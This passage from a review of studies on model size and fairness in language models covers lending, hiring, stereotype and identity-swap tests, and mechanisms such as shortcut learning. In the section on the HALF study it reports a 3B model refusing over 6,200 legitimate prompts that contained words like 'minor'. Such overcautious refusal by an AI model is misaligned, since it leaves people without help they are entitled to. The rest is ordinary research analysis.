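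| Mild, such as open-ended conversation | 41.0 | 52.7 | 55.0 |

Larger models were clearly fairer only in the mild category. In the severe category, whose stakes are closest to those of lending, size made almost no difference. The 3B model did better than the 1B in all three categories, so the evidence against larger models being fairer comes mostly from the 8B. The researchers assign all three models to Llama 3.2, but Meta's 8B model belongs to an earlier release, so the difference between the 3B and 8B results may not reflect size alone.

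The evidence from small models is mixed. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* tests two sizes of SmolLM2 on the biographies task. Going from 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters doubled accuracy from 14% to 29% and cut the gap between men and women from 24 points to 13. That gap compares the occupations a model predicts for each sex, so even a perfect model would have one. In the income tests by Tenorio and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B had a wider true-positive-rate gap between White and Black people than Gemma 3 1B in five of the eight set-ups that included examples, and a narrower one in the other three. These two models differ in generation as well as size.

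In medicine, *FairLLaVA* (2026) tests the 4B and 27B versions of MedGemma, a medical variant of Gemma, on chest X-rays. The gaps were small, but the models also performed poorly. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) found that a Llama 3.2 1B model trained on patient records had a true-positive rate about 6 points lower for men than for women, but it did not test a larger Llama.

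Toxicity detection has some of the widest differences between groups. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), accuracy ranged from 41% to 100% depending on which group a comment was about. A larger model could therefore improve average accuracy and still miss most of the abuse aimed at one group.

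## Does the answer change when unfairness is measured by swapping identities?

The answer often changes. When a model must choose between a man and a woman and the text favors neither, the larger model in a family usually shows the stronger preference. When researchers change only the name or group label in a text, the results are mixed. Neither kind of test measures the equality-of-opportunity gap, so a larger model can do better on one measure and worse on another.

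### The same application with a different label

In an identity-swap test, a researcher gives a model the same text twice, changing only a name or group label. For example, they could take a woman's loan application, replace "sex is female" with "sex is male", and see whether the decision changes. The researcher doesn't need to know who repaid, because the two decisions should match whether or not the applicant is qualified. Since only the label changes, a consistent difference must come from it.

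The equality-of-opportunity gap compares different people. Qualified men and qualified women may differ in income, savings or work history, and the gap includes the way the model treats those differences. It can be split into two parts:

gap = file effect + label effect

file effect = approval rate of qualified men − approval rate of qualified women whose applications say "male"

label effect = approval rate of qualified women whose applications say "male" − approval rate of the same women when the applications say "female"

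An identity-swap test measures only the label effect. These invented figures show how a larger model could pass such a test and still have a wider gap:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified men approved | 80% | 90% |
| Qualified women approved | 70% | 75% |
| The same women approved when labeled "male" | 78% | 75% |
| Label effect | 8 points | 0 points |
| File effect | 2 points | 15 points |
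| Equality-of-opportunity gap | 10 points | 15 points |

The larger model ignores the applicant's sex but has a wider gap. This could happen if it penalizes breaks in employment and more of the qualified women have taken time off to raise children. A model can also react strongly to sex and have no gap, if the effect of the rest of the file is +10 points and the effect of the sex label is −10.

Many stereotype tests are less like lending decisions, because they describe two people and give no evidence for choosing either. Without a correct choice, there is no true positive rate, so the equality-of-opportunity gap can't be calculated. These tests measure a preference, which may or may not affect decisions when the model has real evidence.

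### Choosing between a man and a woman

The strongest evidence that larger models are more biased comes from *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 openly available models on the same material in two ways. In the first, the model is asked about one group at a time. For example, it might be given a description of a patient with kidney disease and asked whether "the male" should get priority for a transplant, then asked the same question about "the female". In the second, the model is given both options at once and has to pick one.

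The models reasoned step by step before answering, and the researchers collected 25 answers to each prompt. They also reversed the order of the two options, so that any tendency to pick the first one would cancel out.

When the model sees both people, the measure is simply how often it picks one group minus how often it picks the other. When it sees one at a time, the measure for each pair of questions is

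(yes rate for women − yes rate for men) ÷ (yes rate for women + yes rate for men)

Approving 60% of women and 40% of men gives a score of 0.20, and so does approving 6% of women and 4% of men. The score therefore measures how lopsided the approvals are, but not how many people they affect.

To study size, Marcuzzi and colleagues used 12 dense models, a smaller and a larger one from each of six families. They calculated the correlation between parameter count and the strength of the preference, regardless of which group it favored. A correlation of 1 means that preference rises in a straight line with size, and 0 means there is no such trend. The table gives their correlations for gender. The last column shows the number of families in which the larger model had the stronger preference when given both options, counted from their published scores.

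| Test | What the model decides | Correlation, both at once | Correlation, one at a time | Larger model has stronger preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscrimEvalGen | Who should get a benefit, such as a kidney | 0.82 | 0.02 | 6 of 6 |
| RedditBias | Which of two sentences is odder | 0.71 | 0.46 | 6 of 6 |
| StereoSet | Which of two sentences is odder | 0.69 | 0.68 | 4 of 6 |
| DecodingTrust-Toxicity | Who wrote an abusive message | 0.33 | −0.35 | 6 of 6 |
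| BBQ | Who fits a description in a vague story | 0.20 | −0.24 | 4 of 6 |

The correlation of 0.82 depends heavily on the two models with 70 billion parameters, both versions of Llama. Across the other 10 models, it falls to 0.26. When Marcuzzi and colleagues included all 19 models, some of them mixtures of experts, the correlation was 0.34 for total parameters but 0.84 for the parameters active at any one time.

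Comparisons within families are better evidence. The larger model had the stronger preference in 26 of 30, although some differences were tiny. In the Ministral family, for instance, the preference on the toxicity test rose from 93.0 to 93.2 points.

Whether the larger Llama 3.1 model was more biased than the smaller one depended on whether it had to compare people. On DiscrimEvalGen, when the prompt presented both people, the gap in preference between men and women was 23 points in the 8B model and 77 points in the 70B model. When the prompt presented one person at a time, the gap was 1.2 points in the 8B model and 0.6 points in the 70B model.

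The 70B model favoured women. Its score of 77 points means it gave the benefit to the woman about 89 times in 100. All ten models that Marcuzzi and colleagues studied most closely favoured women on this test, some only slightly. On the toxicity test, the models overwhelmingly named the man as the person who wrote the abuse. A stronger preference in a larger model is still unequal treatment, but it doesn't necessarily disadvantage women.

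These preferences also depended on conditions that a lender could change. Without step-by-step reasoning, the 70B Llama's preference on DiscrimEvalGen fell from 77 points to 24. Azime and colleagues didn't use step-by-step reasoning in their loan study. When the models could answer "Prefer not to answer", the 70B chose that option 92% of the time and the 8B 25%. The preference was then 33 points for the 70B and 25 for the 8B, so most of the difference between the sizes disappeared.

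The models' preferences also depended on the evidence in the text. In a version of BBQ where the text gives the answer, no model favored the stereotyped answer by more than 5 points in either form of the question. A loan application falls between these cases because it contains relevant evidence but doesn't settle whether the applicant will repay. Lenders also usually assess applications one at a time, a setting in which Marcuzzi and colleagues found little preference on most of the tests. Their warning applies more directly to a recruiter who asks a model to choose between two similar candidates.

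### Politicians, countries and companies

Model size had a real but small effect in a much larger identity-swap test. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, inserted the names of 984 politicians, 228 countries and 1,200 companies into thousands of sentences. They tested 16 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using three languages and four kinds of prompt, and collected about 1.9 billion results.

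Each sentence contained enough information to determine the right label. In one, a country announces an ambitious plan but can't support its funding claims when its partners ask for proof. The right label is "Not Credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria. Other tasks included judging a company's financial risk and a politician's leadership.

The researchers calculated the bias score for a name in four steps:

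1. They gave each label a number, such as 3 for positive, 2 for neutral and 1 for negative, and averaged these numbers using the model's probabilities as weights.
2. They subtracted the average result for all the names in the same sentence.
3. They divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the results for that sentence vary from name to name.
4. They averaged the scores over roughly 1,000 sentences for each task.

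A score of 0.1 therefore means that a name typically does a tenth of a standard deviation better than the average name. The average absolute score was 0.105 in the larger models and 0.076 in the smaller ones. The standardized difference between the two groups (Cohen's d) was 0.29, which Elbouanani and colleagues classify as small because it falls between 0.2 and 0.5.

The language of the prompt affected the score more than model size did, with averages of 0.203 in English, 0.085 in Chinese and 0.088 in Russian. Adding solved examples to the prompt had a smaller effect than size, raising the average from 0.074 to 0.092.

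Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the effect of model size harder to interpret. Suppose a name raises a small model's result by 0.20 in half the sentences and lowers it by 0.20 in the rest, but raises a large model's result by 0.02 every time. The small model's changes cancel out, so its score is about zero. The large model scores higher because its changes are consistent, even though they are much smaller. The higher average in larger models could therefore reflect more consistent reactions to names, stronger ones, or both.

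Bias also did not rise steadily with size across individual models. The base version of Qwen3 14B was among the most polarized models in the study, though it is about a fifth the size of the largest one. Other results were consistent with a rise, as Qwen2.5 72B deviated further from neutral than Qwen2.5 32B, and the 8B versions of Llama 3 had political scores close to zero. The study did not include Gemma.

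Comparing size with instruction tuning would be useful, because tuning changed the gap more than size did in the loan study. Elbouanani and colleagues report that tuning reduced the average bias score from 0.432 to 0.346. However, they give the same two figures when comparing how much results vary between languages, so at least one pair is probably a mistake.

The study does connect identity swaps with errors, since every sentence has a correct label and the researchers could check whether the models did worse on some names than on others. The F1 score for North Korea was 0.10 below the average for countries, and scores were significantly lower for the poorest quarter of countries. Accuracy also fell for names with strongly favorable bias scores, so the higher bias scores for female politicians (0.075, against −0.019 for male politicians) are no reason to expect more accurate judgments about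 them.

### Fairer in hiring, less fair in mental health

*HALF* found that size had mixed effects across twelve datasets, several of which test fairness by swapping identities. Its LLaMA models became steadily fairer with size only on tasks where unfairness could do mild harm. On tasks where it could do severe harm, which cover medicine, law, hiring and mental health, average fairness looked almost flat across model sizes.

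But the published averages for the 3B and 8B models, 46.8 and 45.5, appear to be wrong. The scores for the six severe-tier datasets average 45.7 for the 1B, 42.0 for the 3B and 44.5 for the 8B, and the overall totals in *HALF* are consistent with these lower figures. The 1B model was therefore the fairest of the three in the severe tier, so the 3B did not outperform it in every tier. The table shows the score for each dataset, where 1 is the fairest.

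| Severe-tier dataset | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical questions (MedBullets) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Medical questions with misleading cues (BiasMedQA) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| European Court of Human Rights cases | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Mental health posts (CAMS) | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Messages about stress (SAD) | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Hiring (Djinni) | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
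| Average without SAD | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

Hiring is the closest of these to lending. The researchers matched résumés with suitable jobs, changed only the candidate's identity, and compared how often the model accepted each group. The score more than tripled from the 1B model to the 8B model. This is the severe tier's clearest result in favor of larger models, although acceptance rates don't show how well a model chose between candidates.

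The dataset of messages about stress shows the opposite trend, which is why the tier as a whole shows no upward trend. The 3B model refused more than 6,200 prompts on this dataset, including legitimate requests that contained words such as "minor" or "teenager". *HALF* counts the resulting blank answers as unfair. That is reasonable if some groups get help less often than others, but refusing to answer is different from making a biased judgment.

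The 8B model's low score had another cause. Changing the person's identity moved its performance by an average of 14.6 points, so there is no good reason to exclude its result. But the severe-tier average combines a large improvement in hiring with a large decline in one mental health task, so it does not show that size has little effect in high-stakes work.

*HALF* also compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1 mini. The smaller model had the better average in the severe tier, 0.59 against 0.43. Most of the difference came from the clinical questions and the mental health posts, where the full model scored 0.10.

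### Rational men and emotional women

The wording of a stereotype can also change the result. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) compared positive and negative versions of the same idea, such as asking who is more rational or who is more emotional. Their tests included Gemma 3 at 4B and 12B, Llama 3.2 at 3B and Llama 3.1 at 8B.

The bias scores below are for BBQ questions whose text does not settle the answer. A negative score means that the answers go against stereotypes.

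| Category and wording | Gemma 4B | Gemma 12B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, positive | 13.8 | 5.8 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| Gender, negative | 20.6 | 11.7 | 14.4 | 6.7 |
| Race, positive | −2.9 | 1.3 | −2.2 | −0.9 |
| Race, negative | 9.2 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Disability, positive | 11.3 | 17.1 | −13.3 | 0.9 |
| Disability, negative | 17.7 | 43.7 | 28.1 | 13.1 |

The larger model's score was closer to zero in nine of the twelve comparisons. Gemma's gender bias fell by about half under both wordings, but its disability bias grew, and with negative questions it more than doubled. Whether the 12B Gemma looks fairer therefore depends on which identity is tested. The Llama results are weaker evidence about size, because the two models come from different releases.

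In another test, Lim and colleagues counted harmful answers to open-ended prompts about stereotypes. The larger Gemma gave harmful answers at a rate of 1.3% on positive prompts and 0.4% on negative ones, compared with 3.3% and 0.9% for the smaller Gemma. The larger Llama also had a lower rate than the smaller Llama on both kinds of prompt.

They also ran an identity-swap test on a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, in which the text states each person's age, sex and race. The discrimination score is the difference between two groups in the log-odds of a favorable decision, where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p ÷ (1 − p)).

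In one set of positively worded decisions, the score rose from 0.057 in the 3B Llama to 0.126 in the 8B. In Qwen2.5 it rose from 0.051 at 3B to 0.090 at 7B and 0.141 at 14B. These differences are small, since a score of 0.126 would raise a 50% chance of a favorable decision to 53%. But the 8B Llama was more affected by identity than the 3B when it made decisions, even though it relied less on gender stereotypes when it answered negative BBQ questions.

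### Judging call-center workers

Larger models did better in a fairness audit of automated performance reviews, *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026). Call centers use such systems to score workers from transcripts, on questions such as whether the worker greeted the customer. The scores can affect pay and promotion.

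The researchers gave 18 models 3,000 real transcripts and changed details that should not affect the review. In some versions they changed the worker's name and pronouns, and in others they added expressions associated with an ethnic group or a religion. They also varied details unrelated to identity, such as the worker's past scores and politeness. Another language model checked that each new version kept the original meaning.

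The researchers' main measure is the flip rate, the share of yes-or-no judgments that change between two versions of a transcript. Averaged over everything they varied, it ranged from 5.4% in the best model to 13.0% in the worst. Changing the worker's gender flipped an average of 6.8% of judgments. Changing only the worker's name to suggest a different ethnic group flipped 6.0%, and adding linguistic cues raised this to 9.7%.

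Mayilvaghanan and colleagues report less unfairness in larger, more strongly aligned models, meaning those with more training to behave as their developers intend. The difference could therefore come from size, training or both, and the models were also made by different companies. More accurate models were not necessarily fairer, so better judgment may not fully explain the larger models' lower flip rates.

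Another possible explanation is that larger models give steadier answers. Suppose a model ignores names but answers "yes" only 95% of the time when it reads the same transcript repeatedly. Two separate readings will disagree

2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%

of the time. For a model that answers "yes" 98% of the time, the figure is 3.9%. This invented example produces a difference almost as large as the one between the best and worst models in the audit, without any bias at all. Researchers can check for this by giving each model the same transcript twice and comparing the flip rate with the rate after a name change.

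Random variation can give a worker an undeserved bad review, but it doesn't put women or men as a group at a disadvantage. The flip rate also counts changes in both directions. If switching from a man's name to a woman's turns 5% of judgments from yes to no and another 5% from no to yes, the flip rate is 10%, yet women and men get the same share of favorable reviews. Measuring an equality-of-opportunity gap requires knowing the direction of the changes and which workers deserved a "yes".

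### When the prompt resembles a real job

A simple identity-swap test can miss bias that appears in practice. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) examined hiring decisions by several commercial and open models, including Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3. Earlier studies suggested that a short instruction not to discriminate could remove bias in simple tests. Karvonen and Marks added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

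With these additions, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, despite the instructions against bias. The differences favored women over men and Black candidates over White ones. Marcuzzi and colleagues found similar preferences when models had to choose who should get a benefit.

This may be partly because the gap between groups can't be large when a model interviews nearly everyone. With two equally large groups, interview rates can differ by at most 4 percentage points if the model interviews 98% of candidates, but by up to 20 points if it interviews 10%. Two models can therefore look equally fair under a lenient prompt but treat people quite differently under a stricter one.

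If a 9B and a 27B model both show almost no difference between men and women in a short, lenient prompt, an employer still can't tell from that result which one would be fairer in a real hiring round. The larger model might also follow an instruction to be selective more closely and reject more people, which could widen its gap even if its preference between the groups is no stronger. Researchers could distinguish a stronger preference from greater selectivity by giving both models the same realistic prompt, setting the cutoffs so that each accepts the same share of candidates, and swapping the names.

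## How could extra parameters narrow or widen a group gap?

Extra parameters could narrow a gap by helping a model learn patterns that hold for small groups as well as large ones. They could also widen it by helping the model fit misleading patterns or absorb more stereotypes from its training text. Experiments support both effects, and which one appears depends partly on pretraining, how well the training data represent each group, and the prompt. Much of the evidence comes from older or smaller models. Later researchers tested several of the explanations on LLaMA, but not in lending tasks, and none compared Gemma models of different sizes.

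### Learning patterns that hold for rare groups

Suppose a short work history usually predicts missed repayments, but not among women returning to work after raising children. A small model may learn only the general rule. A larger one may also learn which details identify these women. It then approves more of the qualified women, and the gap narrows.

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on image and text classifiers. In all four tasks, a misleading cue usually predicts the right answer but fails for a rare group. They measured worst-group error, the highest error rate among the groups.

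| Task | Misleading cue | Rare group | Its share of the training examples | Worst-group error in larger pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird or water bird? | Background | Water birds on land | 56 of 4,795 | Fell |
| Blond or not? | Sex | Blond men | 1,387 of 162,770 | No clear change |
| Lipstick or not? | Earrings | Earrings but no lipstick | 4,516 of 162,770 | No clear change |
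| Does one sentence follow from another? | Words such as "no" and "never" | Sentences that follow despite such a word | 1,483 of 205,357 | Fell |

On the bird photos, going from an 18-layer to a 152-layer network cut worst-group error by about 18%. These networks had already learned from a large general dataset before training on birds. When training started from random weights instead, larger networks did neither better nor worse on the rare groups. Gemma and LLaMA are pretrained, so the result from the pretrained networks is more relevant to them. But hair color was the only task that compared men and women, and size made no clear difference on that task.

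LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that larger pretrained models generally did better for the worst-served group, but only when the researchers suitably balanced the training data between the possible answers. One common balancing method, showing examples of the rarer answer more often, made accuracy for that group collapse as training went on, both on celebrity photos and on online comments. The researchers believe the models overfitted to the few rare examples that were repeated.

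In the photograph tests by Tan and colleagues, larger Gemma and Llama models were more accurate for the worst-served group. That fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it, because a larger model could improve for that group without relying less on crude cues.

### Fitting a shortcut and memorizing the exceptions

A model with enough parameters can fit every training example, including those that contradict its general rule. It can use a misleading cue for most people and memorize the exceptions. Memorizing them doesn't help with new applicants, so the model gets new exceptions wrong. If the exceptions come mostly from one group, the gap widens.

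Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found this pattern in image classifiers. They trained a network from scratch to recognize blond hair, in versions up to 96 times as wide as the narrowest. To make the rare groups count, they gave each photo a weight of

1 ÷ (its group's share of the training data)

Blond men make up 0.85% of the photos, so each of their photos counted about 117 times as much as in ordinary training. The bird test used a simpler classifier on top of a fixed, pretrained network.

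| Worst-group error | Best smaller model | Models large enough to fit every training example |
|---|---|---|
| Hair color | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Birds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

The larger models were more accurate on average. They made no mistakes on the blond men in the training photos, but in the test their error rate was highest for blond men.

To find out why, Sagawa and colleagues created 3,000 artificial cases with two clues to the right answer. One clue is genuine but noisy. The other is very clear but points the wrong way in 10% of cases. A model that has to fit all the cases must memorize whatever its chosen clue gets wrong. With the genuine clue, that is about 16% of cases, because the signal is only one standard deviation from the dividing line. The count is then

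- genuine clue: 0.16 × 3,000 ≈ 480 cases to memorize
- misleading clue: 0.10 × 3,000 = 300 cases to memorize

The misleading clue leaves fewer cases to memorize than the genuine one, and the large models relied on it. If it failed in half of the cases, the models would have to memorize 1,500 of them, and the genuine clue would be easier to use. Consistent with this, larger models in the simulations no longer hurt the worst-served group when the groups were equal in size.

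The researchers also proved a version of this for a simple linear model. When exceptions make up at most one case in 2,001 and the misleading clue is clear enough, a sufficiently large model gets at least two thirds of the worst-served group wrong, while a small model can get less than a quarter wrong.

As a remedy, Sagawa and colleagues removed photos at random until every group was as small as the smallest, which left 3.4% of the hair-color data. Larger models then did better for the worst-served group, with an error of 15.1%.

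*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traced this memorization to a small share of a network's neurons, which strongly affect minority examples in training but barely affect majority ones. *FairDropout* (2025) found on the celebrity photos that switching off fewer neurons was enough to change the prediction for a minority example than for a majority one.

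### Does this apply to pretrained language models?

The 2020 result probably doesn't explain the loan study. Extra size was harmful only when the researchers gave rare groups extra weight. Without the weights, worst-group error was high at every size. Pham's team didn't use such weights, so the two results are compatible.

Memorizing everything also requires many parameters for each training example. LLaMA 3 trained on about 15 trillion word pieces, nearly 1,900 per parameter of the 8B model and more than 200 per parameter of the 70B, so neither model can memorize all of them. The loan study's zero-shot prompts also contained no exceptions to learn from.

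A bank that trained a model on its own records would be in a different position. With the German file's 800 training applicants, a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA would have almost 90 million parameters for each one. Lee and colleagues found their widest gaps after training a 70B Llama on a few hundred homeless clients, most of them men. They trained only one size, so we can't tell from their result whether a smaller model would have had narrower gaps.

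*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) trained several sizes of LLaMA on data with misleading cues. The table shows accuracy on an instruction-following task when 90% of the training data contained the cue. SFT trains a model on example answers, while KTO and DPO use people's judgments of answers.

| Training method | LLaMA 3.2 3B | LLaMA 3.1 8B | LLaMA 3.1 70B |
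|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 33.8% | 33.4% | 31.4% |
| KTO | 45.0% | 33.0% | 41.6% |
| DPO | 35.8% | 37.2% | 38.2% |

The smallest model did best with two of the methods and worst with the third, so larger size did not consistently make LLaMA more or less vulnerable to misleading cues. The cues were unrelated to demographic groups, so this tests the mechanism but does not measure a group gap.

A model can also pick up a shortcut from its prompt, without further training. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) reported that larger models were more likely to exploit shortcuts in the prompt's solved examples, and that a shortcut could work after appearing just once. Loan examples in which only the men repaid could therefore mislead a larger model more than a smaller one.

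*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) found a similar pattern in LLaMA 2. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the larger chat models relied more on misleading cues, whether or not the prompt included solved examples. But when the models reasoned step by step, the 70B model did best on most of the datasets. The loan study didn't use step-by-step reasoning, so its conditions were closer to those in which the larger LLaMA 2 models did worse.

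### Absorbing stereotypes

A larger model also learns more of the associations in its training text, including those between jobs and sexes. If it relies on them when the evidence is hard to interpret, a larger share of its remaining mistakes will disadvantage the same group.

Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, tested this on three older model families. They first had two of the families fill in the missing pronoun in sentences like "___ worked as an engineer". The larger models leaned more strongly towards the pronoun for the sex more common in the job.

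They then used Winogender, a set of paired sentences that differ only in a pronoun. In one pair, an engineer tells a client that "she" or "he" would need more time to finish a project, and the model has to work out that the pronoun refers to the engineer. A mistake is stereotyped if the model fails only with "she", and anti-stereotyped if it fails only with "he".

Larger models gave matching answers to more of the pairs, so they made fewer gender errors, but stereotyped errors made up a larger share of all their mistakes. From the smallest to the largest model, that share rose from 17% to 41% in DeBERTa, from 11% to 21% in RoBERTa, and from 9% to 16% in T5.

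Both can be true at once. The next table applies the DeBERTa percentages to invented totals.

| | Smallest DeBERTa | Largest DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| All mistakes | 300 | 100 |
| Stereotyped mistakes | 51 (17%) | 41 (41%) |
| Anti-stereotyped mistakes | 9 (3%) | 0 (0%) |
| Stereotyped minus anti-stereotyped | 42 | 41 |

The larger model makes a third as many mistakes and fewer stereotyped ones, but the share of mistakes that are stereotyped more than doubles. The bottom row, which is the closest measure to a group gap, hardly changes.

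In lending, a gap against women narrows only if the wrongful refusal rate falls by more percentage points for women than for men. Suppose a small model refuses 20% of qualified women and 16% of qualified men, and a larger one refuses 5% and 2%. The gap narrows from 4 points to 3, but a qualified woman's risk of refusal rises from 1.25 times a qualified man's to 2.5 times.

*Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2025) tested the stereotype explanation on base LLaMA models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. In the explicit test, a model agrees or disagrees with a stereotype. In the implicit test, it picks two names from a mixed list of ten to complete a sentence that links, for example, one person with a career and another with family. As size and training data increased, explicit bias fell and implicit bias rose. The 405B model agreed with 3% of the stereotypes but completed about 72%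 of the sentences in line with them.

The rise may partly reflect larger models' better ability to follow the instructions. A model that picked two of the ten names at random would produce the stereotyped pairing only 28% of the time (5/10 × 5/9), so a small model could score low because it failed to follow them. The models also come from several generations, trained on between 2 and 15 trillion word pieces of text, which makes it hard to attribute the changes to size alone. Explicit bias also did not fall with size in the two tuned models in the study. The tuned LLaMA 3.1 405B agreed with 21% of the stereotypes on average, and the tuned LLaMA 2 70B with almost none.

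Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitBBQ*, found a similar split with different questions. They took BBQ questions that the text doesn't settle and replaced labels such as "old man" with hints such as wrinkles. These are the BBQ bias scores:

| | Group stated | Group hinted at |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.06 | 0.34 |
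| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.08 | 0.33 |

The larger Llama was slightly less biased when the text stated the group and more biased when the text only hinted at it. The two Llamas come from different releases, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models show no such pattern. Still, a lender who deletes the sex column leaves many hints in the file, such as part-time work or a gap in employment, and a larger model may be better at detecting them.

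### What the training text contains

If extra parameters help a model reproduce its training text more faithfully, their effect on bias should depend on that text. In *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) checked this by training BERT, an older language model, at four sizes from 11 to 110 million parameters. They trained one set of models on Wikipedia, one on Common Crawl (a huge collection of web pages), and one on both.

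| As the model grew | Trained on Wikipedia | Trained on Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Link between jobs and "he" or "she" | Slightly stronger | Weaker |
| Negative words about identity groups | More, but fewest overall | More, and most overall |

The texts themselves differ in the same ways. "Professor" is more strongly associated with male pronouns in Wikipedia than in Common Crawl, and Common Crawl has more negative sentences about most of the groups. When the researchers combined the two texts, the link between jobs and pronouns showed no consistent trend with size.

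Ali and colleagues then trained all the models to detect toxic comments and measured how often each wrongly flagged harmless comments about some 50 identity groups. If leaving a comment up counts as approving it, a wrongly flagged comment is a wrongful refusal, and differences in the rate of wrongful refusals between groups are equality-of-opportunity gaps. Larger models wrongly flagged fewer comments, and their rates varied less between groups, whichever text they had learned from. A model can therefore absorb more bias from its training text and still make more equal decisions after training on a task.

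Part of this narrowing occurs because accuracy limits how large a gap can be. But comments containing words such as "gay" and "homosexual" had unusually high error rates at every size. The researchers think these words appeared too often in the toxic examples used for the task. Their largest model is tiny by current standards, and the smaller Gemma in the loan study has 84 times as many parameters.

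*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) increased the number of training examples for models that link images and text, without changing the models' size. With 100 billion examples, differences in performance between groups shrank but the association between gender and occupation did not, the same pattern that appeared in BERT.

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared 25 mixtures of training text in 1-billion-parameter models. They measured how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, so 50% means no preference. The models scored 61.0% with one text collection, 61.9% with another, and 63.5% with a mixture of one quarter the first and three quarters the second. Mixing in other text therefore doesn't reliably reduce a bias.

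They also measured which words occur together in the training text more often than expected by chance. The models tended to favor stereotyped wording more strongly where the text did. In the 1B version of OLMo 2, an openly documented model, most of the bias appeared in the first 7% of pretraining and changed little afterwards. Yahia and colleagues examined the inner workings of one LLaMA model, LLaMA 3.2 1B, but didn't vary its training text. Separating the effects of size and training text in LLaMA or Gemma would require training several sizes from scratch on different texts.

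### Following an instruction to be fair

Larger models are usually better at following instructions. If a user asks for a decision that ignores race or sex, a larger model may adjust its answers more, which would narrow the gap. This explanation applies only when the prompt contains such a request.

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested eight Anthropic models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. On BBQ questions whose text doesn't give the answer, the bias score stayed near zero up to 22 billion parameters and then rose to about 0.20. Asking for an unbiased answer cut the largest model's score by 43%, to about 0.11. Having the model also reason about how to avoid stereotypes cut the original score by 84%, to about 0.03.

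The researchers concluded that this ability emerges at 22 billion parameters. But the smaller models showed almost no bias to remove on this test, so the threshold may partly reflect the model size at which the bias first appears.

They also asked the models whether a law professor should admit a student to a class, changing only the student's race. Without a request for fairness, the 52B model was about 15 percentage points less likely to admit Black students than White ones. With the request, it was about 5 points more likely to admit them. With the same request, the 175B model went from 15 points against Black students early in its training on human feedback to 10 points in their favor at the end. A lender who added a fairness instruction could therefore reverse a disparity instead of removing it.

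Later studies weaken the link between self-correction and model size. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) challenged the 22-billion-parameter threshold. *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (2025) trained LLaMA 3 8B to correct its answers, and it reached perfect accuracy on four of five tasks, better than smaller models. But without special training, asking a model to correct itself can lower its scores. Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 9.5 points this way on the benchmarks in *Self-Debias* (2026).

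The largest models do not always respond best to instructions to reduce bias. *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration* (2026) told three models, including Llama 3.3 70B, to remove the bias from their answers, and found that bias did not fall consistently with size. In tests by Vedula and colleagues, a fairness instruction with five solved examples reduced hinted-at bias by 66% in Llama 3.3 70B, the smallest reduction among the eight open models. The largest reduction was 99%, in Phi-4-mini, which has about 4 billion parameters.

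Marcuzzi and colleagues told models to answer at random, which should remove any preference between groups. On the test of who should get a benefit such as a kidney, Llama 3.1 70B still showed a preference of 72 points, close to the 77 without the instruction.

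## What else differs between a small and a large model of one family?

The larger model in a family has usually been trained on more text, and developers often train the smaller one to match a larger model's output. Comparing two sizes therefore also means comparing two training recipes. Of the two main pairs in the loan study, Llama 3 8B and 70B come fairly close to differing only in size, but Gemma 2 9B and 27B do not.

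### How Google and Meta made each size

In the table below, tokens are the word pieces a model processes in pretraining, and T stands for trillion. A distilled model was trained on the output of a larger model. Developers make a pruned model by removing parts of a larger one and training what is left.

| Family | Sizes | Training tokens | Distilled or pruned? | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
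| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | 2T, 8T, 13T | 2B and 9B distilled, 27B from scratch | Answers mostly from a larger model, then human feedback |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 2T, 4T, 12T, 14T | All distilled | Distillation from a large tuned model, then reinforcement learning |
| Gemma 4 | E2B, E4B, 12B, 26B-A4B, 31B | Not published | Not stated | Similar to Gemma 3, plus a reasoning mode |
| Llama 3 | 8B, 70B | About 15T each | No | Example answers, then people's preferences |
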